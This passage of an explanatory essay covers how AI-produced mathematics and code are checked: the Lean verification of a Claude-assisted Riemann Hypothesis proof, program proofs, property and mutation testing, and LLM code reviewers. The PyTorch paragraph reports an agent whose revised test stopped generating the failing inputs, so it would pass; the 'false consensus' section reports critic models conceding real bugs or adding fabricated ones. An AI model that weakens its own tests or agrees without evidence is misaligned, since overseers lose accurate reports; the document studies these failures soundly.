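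Alpöge published a four-page announcement and the proof itself, which exists only in Lean. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean FRO endorsed.

The communities began with the statement, which came from Mathlib rather than from Alpöge. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the formal statement and much of the theory around it. To check that the 17 million lines prove it, community members put the statement into a separate file that imports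 only Mathlib, then compared it with Alpöge's theorem using Comparator and a similar function in con-leche. Both found a match.

Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who worried about OpenAI's unformalised results, kept a public log of the checks. HeadTopics reports that he found the proof relied only on the three standard axioms. That supports Alpöge's claim to have formalised the arguments "without assumptions", made in the announcement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Sutherland also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This is a sensible way to test a definition, because if Mathlib's version had been accidentally empty, it would probably have been useless for deriving a substantial result stated in different terms.

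Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, one rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced every byte of the export, which is more than 61.5 billion bytes long. The matching exports show that everyone was checking the same object. They don't rule out malicious code in the project, but such code could not reach the checkers, because they worked on the export.

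The checkers ran surprisingly quickly. HeadTopics reports that nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third checker, lean4lean, went through the modules one by one and at first hit its step limit on five of them. It accepted those too with a higher limit.

It is unclear whether the official kernel had finished checking the full export. The Lean and Mathlib communities included it among the checkers that had processed the export. But *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that in Sutherland's log for 22 November the official kernel's pass over the full export was still running, as was an end-to-end check. Someone else may have finished such a run earlier. Even if nobody had, ENTER.CO reports that the official kernel had already accepted each module separately, and independent checkers had accepted the whole.

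The certificate covers the Riemann Hypothesis in its classical form. Alpöge's library also contains a proof of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. con-leche confirmed that the library proves all five of the main theorems chosen for comparison. These proofs don't cover wider classes of functions. Alpöge wrote only that he expected to prove the extended hypothesis with more time.

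The files are public, and anyone with a large enough computer can run the checkers. This allows independent checking by a sceptic who might doubt the announcement because Anthropic had floated on the stock exchange only the day before. It is also an advantage over ordinary peer review, in which an author's reputation often affects how much effort a referee puts in.

This case also has no mismatch between paper and code like the one Bastounis and colleagues found in the Navier–Stokes work, but only because there is no paper or other version that people can read yet. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it, ENTER.CO reports. Alpöge has acknowledged that it uses methods outside his field that he doesn't fully understand. When somebody writes a readable account, readers will have to check whether it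 describes the same proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its million-dollar prize for the problem. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, noted that the rules predate AI. The article adds that any award will have to wait until formal verification is complete.

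### Proofs about programs

The same kernel can check proofs about software, but somebody must first write the program in Lean or translate it into Lean.

Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, of the company Runtime Verification, describe the translation route in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026). They applied it to cryptographic Rust code as part of an Ethereum Foundation project. Charon and Aeneas, or alternatively Hax, convert the Rust code to Lean. Two libraries, ArkLib and CompPoly, formally define the mathematics that the code should implement. Two AI systems, Aristotle and Aleph, then write proofs that connect the code to these definitions, and Lean's kernel checks every proof.

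Klaus and colleagues conclude that the AI output can't compromise soundness. This is true of the proofs, which makes writing them a good job for an AI system, since a bad attempt only wastes time. But the kernel doesn't check the Rust program itself. If the conversion tool translates a Rust operation incorrectly, the kernel will correctly accept a theorem about a slightly different program. Users therefore have to trust the conversion tools and the mathematical definitions, as well as the compiler that turns the Rust code into machine instructions.

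The other route is to write the program in Lean. In a talk in May 2026, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that a general-purpose AI system had converted from C. De Moura is the chief architect of the Lean FRO. The AI-written version passed the test suite, and the AI system proved a theorem about it, which in ordinary notation reads:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d \quad \text{whenever } d \text{ is smaller than } 1024^3 \text{ bytes}$$

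Here d is any data and ℓ is any compression level. No test suite could establish this property, because there are too many possible files below the one-gibibyte limit to test. It is also the property that users of a compression program care about most, since a violation means lost data.

But the theorem doesn't require the compressed output to be smaller than the input or readable by other zlib programs. A useless "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it at every level, even without the size limit. The theorem also doesn't cover what the decompressor does with corrupted files that no compressor produced, which attackers often send. Evidence for these properties has to come from further theorems or from tests.

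### What a proof about a program leaves out

Specifications often omit running time, which can be serious in security software. For example, a function might compare a submitted password with the stored one, character by character, and stop at the first difference. It is easy to prove that this function gives the right answer for every input. But it takes slightly longer when the first few characters are right, so an attacker who can measure the difference can find the password one character at a time. For eight lower-case letters, this cuts the worst case from 26⁸ guesses, about 209 billion, to 8 × 26 = 208. A safer function that always compares every character has the same outputs, so any theorem about outputs alone holds for both.

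A proof also leaves out the environment unless someone models it. A theorem about zlib in Lean assumes that the compiler translates the program faithfully and that memory returns what the program stored. It also relies on the caller to keep the input within the size limit. If an application passes in a two-gibibyte file, the theorem is still true but doesn't guarantee the result.

A large system can contain both verified and unverified components. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it had partnered with the firm Nethermind to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube in Lean. SP1 Hypercube runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that it ran the program correctly, and the chips are components of it. In May 2026, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discussed a bug in the system. The post describes the verification as establishing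 some strong security properties for certain parts of SP1 Hypercube, which is much narrower than a casual reader might assume from the word "all". A prospective user would have learned more from the exact theorems and a list of the components they cover than from the announcement.

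## Property testing: checking by sampled cases

Most software has no machine-checked proof, and people check it by running it on sample inputs. A pass is stronger evidence of correctness when a faulty artifact is more likely to fail on any one sample. Testers of ordinary software rarely know that likelihood, but for a few mathematical tasks it has a guaranteed minimum, whatever the fault is.

### Checking a matrix product

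Suppose a program multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C. Recomputing C by the textbook method takes n³ multiplications. *Fast Probabilistic Algorithms* (Freivalds, 1979) describes a test that needs far fewer. It picks a random vector r, with each entry equally likely to be 0 or 1, and compares A(Br) with Cr. This requires three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² multiplications per trial. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million instead of a billion.

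In this small example the bottom right entry of C should be 50:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

For r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the test catches the error. It also catches the error for r = (1, 1), but not for (1, 0) or (0, 0), which multiply the wrong entry by zero. One trial therefore has a 50% chance of catching this error.

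Any wrong product passes one trial with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry D_ij. Entry i of Dr is D_ij·r_j plus terms that don't involve r_j. With the rest of r fixed, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes this entry by D_ij, so it can't be zero for both values. At least one of the two equally likely values therefore exposes the error. A wrong product passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, just under one in a million.

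The check never rejects a correct product, and a pass divides the odds of a defect by more than a million, compared with three in the worked example at the start. This factor follows from the algebra, while the earlier one required measuring the verifier's error rates first.

The guarantee requires that whoever produced C could not predict r. A generator that knew r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column. Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*, describe removing even some of the randomness while still checking faster than one can multiply as a longstanding challenge. Their algorithms handle products with few wrong entries.

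Rounding is a more common problem, because computers usually store numbers to limited precision, so A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when C is as accurate as it could be. In *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection*, Turmon, Granat and colleagues use related checksum tests on matrix and Fourier routines, partly to catch hardware faults. They have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. A tighter tolerance catches smaller errors but brings back false rejections.

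### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of such tests. A *program checker* runs alongside a program and checks its answer on one input at a time. If the program is right on every input, the checker must accept with high probability. If the answer on this input is wrong, the checker must flag it with high probability. If the answer is right but the program is wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or flag it. This is a more modest aim than showing that the program is correct, since a program that is wrong on even one input counts as buggy (course notes, *Lecture 10*).

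The classic example concerns graphs, which are networks of points and links. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a program answers that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. Claims that something doesn't exist are usually hard to check, and confirming this one directly could mean trying every relabelling. Instead, the checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen graph, and asks the program whether the result is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the checker chose G. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled G looks the same as a shuffled H, so the program's answer can match the checker's choice only half the time. Twenty rounds again reduce the chance of a false acceptance to below one in a million.

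Another test checks for a pattern across a program's answers. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y, as when f multiplies its input by a constant and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proposed checking this equation for randomly chosen x and y. *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* describes their method as the first linearity test. According to *Lecture 12* (Rubinfeld and Rawangwong, 2026), if a trial fails with probability δ < 2/9, some linear function agrees with f on at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. So a function that differs from every linear function on more than 1% of inputs fails more than 1% of trials, and 138 trials will reject it with probability at least 3/4.

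The condition on δ can't be relaxed. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong give an example due to Coppersmith, in which f(x) is 0, 1 or −1 when x has remainder 0, 1 or 2 respectively after division by three. The equation fails only when x and y both have remainder 1 or both have remainder 2, which happens in 2/9 of trials. Yet the closest linear function, which is zero everywhere, agrees with f on only a third of inputs.

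A pass shows that the program is close to some linear function, which may be the wrong one. A program that should multiply by 5 but multiplies by 3 passes every trial.

Linearity also lets the checker repair answers. To find f(x), it picks a random y and adds the program's answers for y and x − y. If the program agrees with the linear function f on at least 7/8 of inputs, both answers are right at least 3/4 of the time, and the most common total over many repetitions is almost certainly correct, even if the program always gives the wrong answer for x.

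### Testing a round trip

Few everyday programs have algebra this convenient. *Property-based testing* keeps the random inputs but loses the guaranteed chance of catching a fault. QuickCheck, a library for the language Haskell, popularised the method in 2000, and Hypothesis is a similar library for Python. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe the aim as checking

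$$\forall x \in X:\ \text{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

on a sample of inputs. Here X is the set of possible inputs, pre(x) means that x is one the program is supposed to handle, and P is the property relating x to the output f(x). The tester has to supply the property and an *input generator*, which draws valid inputs. The library does the rest.

Consider a simple compression scheme that replaces each run of a letter with its length and the letter, so "aaab" becomes "3a1b". Decoding should give back the original string. In Hypothesis the test is short:

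```
@given(st.text(alphabet="ab", max_size=20))
def test_round_trip(s):
    assert decode(encode(s)) == s
```

The first line describes the inputs, which are strings of up to 20 letters, each "a" or "b". The last line is the property. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default.

Suppose the decoder reads only one digit for each length. It works until a run reaches ten letters, when the encoder writes "10a" and the decoder reads this as one "0" followed by an "a" it can't interpret. Hypothesis might first hit the bug on a 17-letter string with twelve b's in a row. It then *shrinks* this counterexample by deleting and simplifying letters as long as the test still fails, and ends with ten a's. Nine a's would pass, so the shrunk case makes it fairly clear that the two-digit length causes the failure.

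Whether the test finds the bug at all depends heavily on the input generator. Among strings of 20 letters drawn uniformly from "a" and "b", about 1.2% contain a run of ten or more, so 100 such strings expose the bug about 69% of the time. With all 26 letters, only about one string in 500 billion contains such a run. The property and the decoder are the same in both cases, but the second test is almost useless against this bug. (Hypothesis doesn't draw uniformly, so its own chances would be different.)

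The round-trip test has a gap like the one in the zlib theorem, since an encoder and decoder that both return the string unchanged would pass. It also misses mistakes that the two share. If both put the letter before the number, every round trip succeeds, but other programs that follow the specification can't read the files.

### Testing without a known answer

*Metamorphic testing* checks a relation between the outputs for related inputs, so, like the round-trip test, it doesn't require knowing the correct output for any of them. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example sin(π − x) = sin(x), which a tester can check without knowing the sine of any number. Checking this relation won't catch every error, because a function that always returns zero also satisfies it.

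Program manuals contain many such relations. In a file for cron, the Unix job scheduler, a line that starts with "@weekly" should run at the same times as one that starts with "0 0 * * 0". Naziri and colleagues also describe tests for software that serves language models, where a response often has no single correct value. One test checks that the response to a prompt doesn't depend on which other prompts the software is handling at the same time.

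*Differential testing* compares the program with a second implementation of the same thing, which may be another function in the same program. In the PostgreSQL database, the function nth_value returns the value in the nth row of a selected range, and array_agg returns all the values in the range as a list. The nth item of the list should therefore equal the result of nth_value. An AI agent wrote a test of this for Naziri and colleagues, and the test failed. For a range that left out rows tied with the current one, array_agg returned a value but nth_value returned none.

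A disagreement proves that at least one of the two is wrong, though someone still has to work out which. The PostgreSQL test discards any query that the server rejects, without making a comparison, so it can't detect a server that wrongly rejects valid queries.

If no second implementation exists, the tester can sometimes write one. For cronie, a version of cron, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules for job times and compared it with a program that lists upcoming runs. A job scheduled for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, should not run on a Monday, but the program also listed a run at midnight on Monday.

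Other behaviour is documented but hard to see from outside. The cron manual explains which lines are jobs and which are settings, but cronie doesn't print how it has read a line. The agent got round this by using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings per file. Its test writes 1,000 settings and then the line being tested, so cronie reports an error only if it reads that line as another setting. Naziri and colleagues point out that this test relied on knowledge beyond the property itself.

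### What a run of passes shows

If each input a tester draws has probability p of making the program fail, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. So after 3,000 tests with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The 95% bound is roughly 3/n, so running ten times as many tests without a failure lowers it tenfold.

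"95% confidence" here means that a program with a failure rate above the bound would have failed at least one test more than 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular program has a 95% probability of meeting the bound, because that probability also depends on what share of the programs being tested exceed the bound.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If each character is drawn at random from 26 letters, the faulty decoder would easily pass 3,000 tests, and its failure rate on those inputs is far below 0.1%. But a user who compresses scanned forms, which have long runs of blank space, would hit the bug all the time.

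Rare faults are hard to find even when the distribution is right. Suppose a function takes a 32-bit whole number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, and is wrong for exactly one of them. The chance that 3,000 uniformly drawn tests include it is about one in 1.4 million. Random testing would need nearly 13 billion tests for a 95% chance of finding it. Trying all 4.3 billion values once would be quicker and certain to find it.

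If a program gives a wrong result for one input in a million, only about one random test in a million will fail. This is the main difference from Freivalds' test, where one wrong entry among a million in a matrix product makes half of all trials fail, because the check mixes every entry into its result. Most users would never notice the program's fault, but an attacker who knows which input triggers it can supply that input on purpose.

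### Language models that propose the properties

Property-based testing is less common than testing with fixed examples, largely because people find it hard to think of good properties. Language models can read a program's documentation and suggest properties. An early tool, Proptest-AI, gave a model the documentation of one Python function at a time. According to Naziri and colleagues, only about 42% of the tests from its best configuration ran without error and passed.

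Maaz and colleagues ran an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent reads the code and documentation, proposes properties that the code is supposed to have, then writes Hypothesis tests for them and runs the tests. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the failure is a bug or a false alarm. If it is a false alarm, the agent changes the test and tries again.

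The agent produced 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 from the 80% that a model had scored highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and the rest false alarms, and considered 32% worth reporting to the maintainers. At first the two agreed only modestly, which shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell what a program is supposed to do. Of the 21 reports that got the top score under a later scoring scheme, 18 were valid.

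Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug, based on $5.56 per report and 56% of reports being valid. They apply that percentage to every report, although they didn't sample the lowest-scoring fifth. If none of those were valid, the cost would be about $12.40 per valid bug, which is still cheap compared with a programmer's time.

The researchers reported five of the bugs, and maintainers merged fixes for three. In NumPy, Python's main numerical library, a function that samples from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative numbers. Another report came from testing the reasonable property that Easter falls on a Sunday. A date library returned dates on other weekdays for the Julian calendar. Its maintainers replied that this was intended but agreed that it was confusing.

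Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, most of which take text in a particular language, such as database queries or C code. The table shows what people found when they checked samples or reports from the two studies.

| What people checked | Number | Real | False alarm or rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maaz and colleagues: random sample from the top 80% of reports | 50 | 28 | 22 | 0 |
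| Maaz and colleagues: reports with top marks | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Naziri and colleagues: unfiltered test failures, agent | 30 | 9 | 21 | 0 |
| Naziri and colleagues: unfiltered test failures, Proptest-AI | 30 | 4 | 26 | 0 |
| Naziri and colleagues: bug reports sent to maintainers | 180 | 109 | 3 | 68 |

The samples of 30 are too small to show that the agent is better than Proptest-AI on this measure, but they do show that most unfiltered failures were false alarms, usually because the test checked for the wrong behavior.

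The 180 reports look much better because they were filtered first. A model discarded failures that it classified as false, and the researchers read and reproduced every bug they reported. Maintainers had confirmed 109 reports and rejected three, leaving 68 undecided. If they rejected all 68, the rejected share would rise from 2% to 39%. The researchers did not review the failures that the model discarded, so nobody knows how many were real bugs.

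Of the 109 confirmed bugs, 65 were new. Other people had independently reported the remaining 44, and Naziri and colleagues counted these only if the first report came after the training cutoff of the model that found the bug. Otherwise the model might have reproduced the bug from its training data.

Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, uncaught errors or programs that hung. The others concerned wrong results, which a tester can't detect without some idea of the correct result. Specialised tools did better on crashes alone. MetaMut, which generates unusual programs to break compilers, found 23 crashes in GCC and Clang, while the agent found four, with no overlap.

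The agent took 78% of its properties from documentation and 14% from code, but for the software that serves language models, the share from code was 38%. A property taken from the code under test can repeat a bug in that code, just as the leap-year verifier's expected answers came from the faulty function.

An agent that revises its own tests can also stop testing for a bug it has already found. While testing a function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, the agent reported a failure for one kind of call, but its final test no longer generated such calls. Anyone who ran only that test would have seen it pass. Naziri and colleagues recommend that evaluations include the agent's reports and that agents record which inputs they exclude.

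In *FM-Agent* (2026), a model first reasons about what each function should do and where the code might depart from that, then writes inputs for the whole system to confirm each suspected bug. Within two days, it found 522 new bugs in AI-written systems of 11,000 to 143,000 lines. The developers' earlier unit tests, differential checks and reviews by several AI agents had missed these bugs.

### Grading the tests

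The number of bugs that tests find depends on how many the program contains. Mutation testing instead evaluates the tests by running them on deliberately altered copies of the program, called *mutants*. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

The table shows which of three properties catch each of five mutants of the correct leap-year function, assuming the tests try enough years of the right kinds.

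| Mutant | Every leap year is divisible by 4 | A century year not divisible by 400 is not a leap year | Every year divisible by 400 is a leap year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rule for century years | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Treats no century year as a leap year | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Tests for divisibility by 2 instead of 4 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Always returns "false" | Missed | Missed | Caught |
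| Uses 500 instead of 400 | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The first property alone scores 20%, and the first two together score 60%. With all three, the score is 100%.

Mutation scores measure how well tests find faults. Naziri and colleagues instead measured branch coverage, which counts how many of a program's alternative paths the tests run, and they note that it doesn't measure the ability to find faults. A test that ran every path of the leap-year function without checking the answers would have 100% coverage, but its mutation score would be zero unless some mutants crashed.

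Some mutants are impossible to catch. For example, replacing 400 with 16 in the leap-year rule never changes the result, because a year divisible by 100 is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400. Testers have to find such mutants and leave them out, or the score will be too low, but deciding whether two programs always return the same results can be difficult.

A perfect score also covers only the mutants that somebody tried. A function that returns "true" only for years divisible by 400 satisfies all three properties in the table but is wrong about 2024. Adding it as a sixth mutant lowers the score to 83% and makes the missing property fairly obvious: a year divisible by 4 but not by 100 is a leap year.

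## Red-team review of code by language models

A red-team reviewer reads the program and looks for anything wrong with it, so nobody has to think of a property for years like 2024 in advance. Models now do a lot of this work, and they both miss bugs and report bugs that don't exist. How reliable their findings are depends largely on what support they have to supply. The table shows four levels of support for a finding about the leap-year function that ignores the rule for century years.

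| The reviewer must supply | Example | What someone else can check |
|---|---|---|
| An opinion | "This doesn't meet the requirement." | Nothing, short of repeating the review |
| A located finding | "Line 2 mishandles century years." | Whether line 2 has that problem |
| A cited line of code | "`return year % 4 == 0` makes no exception for centuries." | Whether the code contains that line and the complaint follows from it |
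| A counterexample | "It returns true for 1900, which was not a leap year." | The function's output for 1900, and the calendar rule |

False alarms get easier to filter out further down the table, because wrong claims get harder to support. But the reviewer also has to drop more real defects because it can't support them in the required form.

### Opinions

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired each of more than 700 small programming tasks with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to decide, without running the programs, whether each one met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for "yes" or "no". Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a corrected program as well.

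The models often rejected correct programs, and they made more mistakes with the more demanding prompts. Jin and Chen suggest that asking for explanations and corrections pushes a model towards finding fault. But the prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the results don't show that models review worse when they reason first.

Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the model's correction on tests, rather than relying on the model's judgment alone.

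A reviewer that only has to give an opinion can report even a slight suspicion, so it should at least miss few defects. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested this on programs with proven security flaws. A typical one is a C program that reserves memory for n four-byte integers. If it calculates the size, 4n, in 32 bits, the result wraps round to zero at 2³². When n is 2³⁰ + 1, 4n is 2³² + 4, which wraps round to 4, so the program reserves room for one integer and then writes more than a billion. Blain and Noiseux found such inputs with Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula.

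They gave 89 of these programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable, ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to all 17 for Mistral Large. Asking for a review seems to bring out knowledge that the models don't use when they write code. On the 50 tasks these programs came from, telling the models to follow good security practice lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

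But every program in the review experiment was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Jin and Chen's results make that a plausible explanation for a perfect score. The sample was also unusual because each program had a flaw that Blain and Noiseux's own analysis tool could prove. This may partly explain why six standard analysis tools together caught only two of the original 90 programs (the review experiment lost one to a timeout).

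### Located findings in everyday use

Language models deployed as code reviewers normally have to locate each problem they report, which saves the developer time, though the finding can still be wrong. A developer proposes a change to shared code as a *pull request*, and the reviewer attaches comments to particular lines. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* explains how to set this up with Codex, the company's coding agent. The model is prompted to review another engineer's change and returns its findings in a fixed format that a script can turn into comments.

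*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI runs on all its own pull requests. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. It draws on CriticGPT, a June 2024 model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. According to the paper, CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical use. Most earlier attempts gave the model little more than the changed lines. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the whole codebase and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

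They deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want comments that maximise

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each C is a cost. Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm does another ten minutes' worth of damage. If a bug would cost an hour later on, it is worth reporting when the chance that it is real exceeds 21%. If it would cost only ten minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%. So a reviewer that follows this rule will keep quiet about a minor bug that is 70% likely to be real.

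Authors change their code after 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. This rate only approximates precision, because an author may act on a wrong comment or ignore a right one. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote on its own, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both, even though it uses the same underlying model as the generator.

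That conclusion may be slightly too favorable. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code, and its recall on AI-written code fell faster as its computing budget shrank. The test used only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it can't measure how many bugs both reviewers miss. Trębacz and colleagues also don't say how many of the 64% of Codex pull requests without comments contain bugs. They warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

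Other deployments have higher figures, but on a looser measure. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 open-source Python projects. Developers resolved all but 15,652 of them, or about 71%, though "resolved" only means that somebody marked the discussion as resolved. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a share of 73.8% at the appliance maker Beko, and points out that closing a discussion doesn't establish that anyone has repaired the fault.

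Only 1,056 of the unresolved comments in the open-source projects had received a reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of these discussions and found that developers most often left a comment unresolved because the suggestion was wrong or because they had made the choice on purpose. A reviewer can hardly avoid flagging deliberate choices by mistake if nobody recorded them.

In a survey described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers said that AI reviewers' comments missed some important issues at least half the time, the most frequent problem in the survey. Asking for more comments may not solve this. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, 2026) examined 7,416 bot comments on 4,532 AI-written pull requests and found lower average quality where bots had commented more. This is only a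 correlation, and difficult changes may attract more comments.

### A critic for the reviewer

Another way to reduce false alarms is to have a second model check the review. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, call this second model the *critic*. It judges the review, while the reviewer judges the code. Their protocol has five steps:

1. The main agent writes a program or a plan. Nobody may edit this artifact during the review.
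2. The reviewer looks for bugs and ends with a verdict of "approve" or "needs changes".
3. A fresh critic reads the same artifact and the review. It decides whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any.
4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds with a revised review. The exchange continues until they agree, for at most five rounds.
5. If they agreed immediately and found no flaws, the protocol accepts the artifact. Otherwise the main agent edits it and a new review begins.

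Freezing the artifact stops the agents from rewriting the code while they still disagree about what is wrong with it.

Qiu and Gill first compared six methods on 105 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. They graded the final programs with hidden tests. One of the methods, MARS, uses three reviewer models that work independently and a fourth model that combines their reviews.

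| Method | Agents | Passed, all 105 tasks | Passed, 57 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| The model criticises its own program | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

(The paper's text also gives 85% and 43 hard tasks for MARS. Its own claim of a five-point lead over MARS fits only the figures shown here.)

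Adding one or two ordinary reviewers made no clear difference. Adversarial Review did better than a single reviewer by about ten programs and better than MARS by about five. With 105 tasks per method, the standard error of a difference between two methods is roughly five percentage points, so the lead over MARS could easily be luck. The lead over a single reviewer is about twice the standard error, which is suggestive. (Every method faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might give a sharper answer.)

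Adversarial Review then came last in a test of the reviews themselves. The test, SWE-PRBench, contains 100 real pull requests, and a model matches the AI reviewer's comments with those from human reviewers. The score is *F1*, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. The verifier in the first worked example, with a precision of 64% and a recall of 70%, has an F1 of 0.67. Adversarial Review scored 0.457, a single reviewer 0.495, MARS 0.501 and two reviewers 0.503.

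This may be because LiveCodeBench grades only the final program, so a false alarm lowers the score only if it leads to a bad edit, while SWE-PRBench counts every unmatched comment against the reviewer.

Qiu and Gill traced the low score to what they call *false consensus*, in which the two models agree without enough evidence. In one case, the critic raised a real bug that the reviewer had missed. The reviewer replied confidently but cited no code, the critic conceded, and the final review omitted the bug. In another case, the reviewer listed one real bug and a few tentative concerns. The critic accepted them all and added a speculative bug of its own, and the grading model classed three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. Pressure to agree can therefore remove real bugs from a review or let false ones through, and either result looks from outside like confirmation by a second checker.

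The researchers then changed only the instructions. The critic must now agree with a finding, disagree and cite code that contradicts it, or state a doubt that it can't yet support. If the critic states a doubt, the reviewer must either cite code that confirms the bug or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding. The reviewer must also include any bug that the critic adds. With these instructions, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the five scores.

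The improvement is plausible but needs testing on new pull requests, because Qiu and Gill wrote the new instructions after studying failures on the same 100 pull requests. The benchmark also treats the human comments as complete, so a reviewer loses points for reporting a real bug that the humans missed.

Requiring reviewers to cite code also makes them miss some defects. If the fault is an omission, such as the deposits that the invoice ignored, there may be no line to cite. An accurate citation can also mislead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a real bug in an Android kernel driver that a model dismissed while filtering warnings. The model relied on a nearby check that seemed to make the code safe, but a negative value from the user could turn into a positive limit and cause an overflow. Human reviewers had overlooked the bug too.

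Qiu and Gill also ran their original protocol, without the new instructions, on the 500 bug reports and feature requests of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 75.2% of them, compared with 71.6% for the same agent without review and 72.6% for MARS, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the agent without review. But an agent that edits code in response to a false alarm can introduce a defect, as happened in a task to add an option for writing tables to the astronomy library Astropy. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The main agent then added a reading function and removed an existing setting, and its patch failed the hidden tests. The agent without review made a smaller change and passed.

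### Counterexamples

Neither model in the Astropy exchange had to show that anything went wrong. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked models to do so by finding counterexamples for 324 incorrect programs from programming contests. Each counterexample had to be an input that the problem allows but that makes the program give the wrong output. A script checked that the input was allowed, and a known correct program supplied the right output. The researchers left out programs that random inputs could easily break.

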